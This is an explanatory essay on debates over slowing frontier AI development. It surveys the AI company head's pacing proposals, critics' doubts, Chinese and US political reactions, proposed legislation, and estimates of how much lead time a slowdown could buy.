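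Once Anthropic has cleared its newest model for internal use, researchers can use it for work on security, alignment and safety, including explaining and checking models, but for two weeks they can't use it to build stronger ones. Catching up would require speeding up explanation more than capability, and this is a small example.

The blogger at Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. That is a serious problem because someone who studies why training becomes unstable might not know until the work is finished whether it will make models safer or cheaper. An independent evaluator could help judge such cases, but only with enough access. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

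### Who objects to slowing down

Some people reject a slowdown because they think their country would lose. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump dismissed the September proposal on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". The Chinese newspaper Global Times described the proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei's conditions made that reaction likely, since he wants China's cooperation but also wants to restrict its access to advanced chips.

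Others don't trust the people making the proposal. In June, Anthropic had already suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* reports that the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted this was a genuine call to slow down and thought Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, but thinks this is a reason not to let the industry regulate itself, particularly when the company proposing the rules is winning. Amodei partly agrees, saying that voluntary commitments aren't enough and that the law should require safeguards.

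Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the November essay within hours by proposing flexible limits on how much smarter than people an AI system could become. The American congressman Greg Casar wants to go further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

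Amodei still thinks that stopping AI development is neither possible nor desirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The writer thezvi complains that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely, or how Anthropic would discover that it was wrong. A better science of deep learning might help Anthropic discover such an error without waiting for an accident.

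### How much time would be enough?

Amodei estimates that Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones. If American companies slowed down alone and used up their whole lead, they would gain at most a year, the lower end of the "year or two" he hoped for in September. To gain more time, they would have to lengthen the lead or persuade China to slow down too. In 2025 he thought well-enforced chip export controls could provide a lead of one or two years.

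*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) argues that even this would be far too short. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which studies how AI might develop. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, and he isn't reassured by the companies' plans to speed up safety research with AI, which he calls nebulous. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing.

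Amodei's 2025 forecast gives Lifland some support. The earliest date Amodei was willing to bet on for a reliable scan was 2030, which is still more than three years away. If a slowdown delayed powerful systems by two years, from 2027 to 2029, they would still arrive before the scan. Amodei's optimism now depends on interpretability arriving sooner than he predicted, or on other safeguards being good enough without it.
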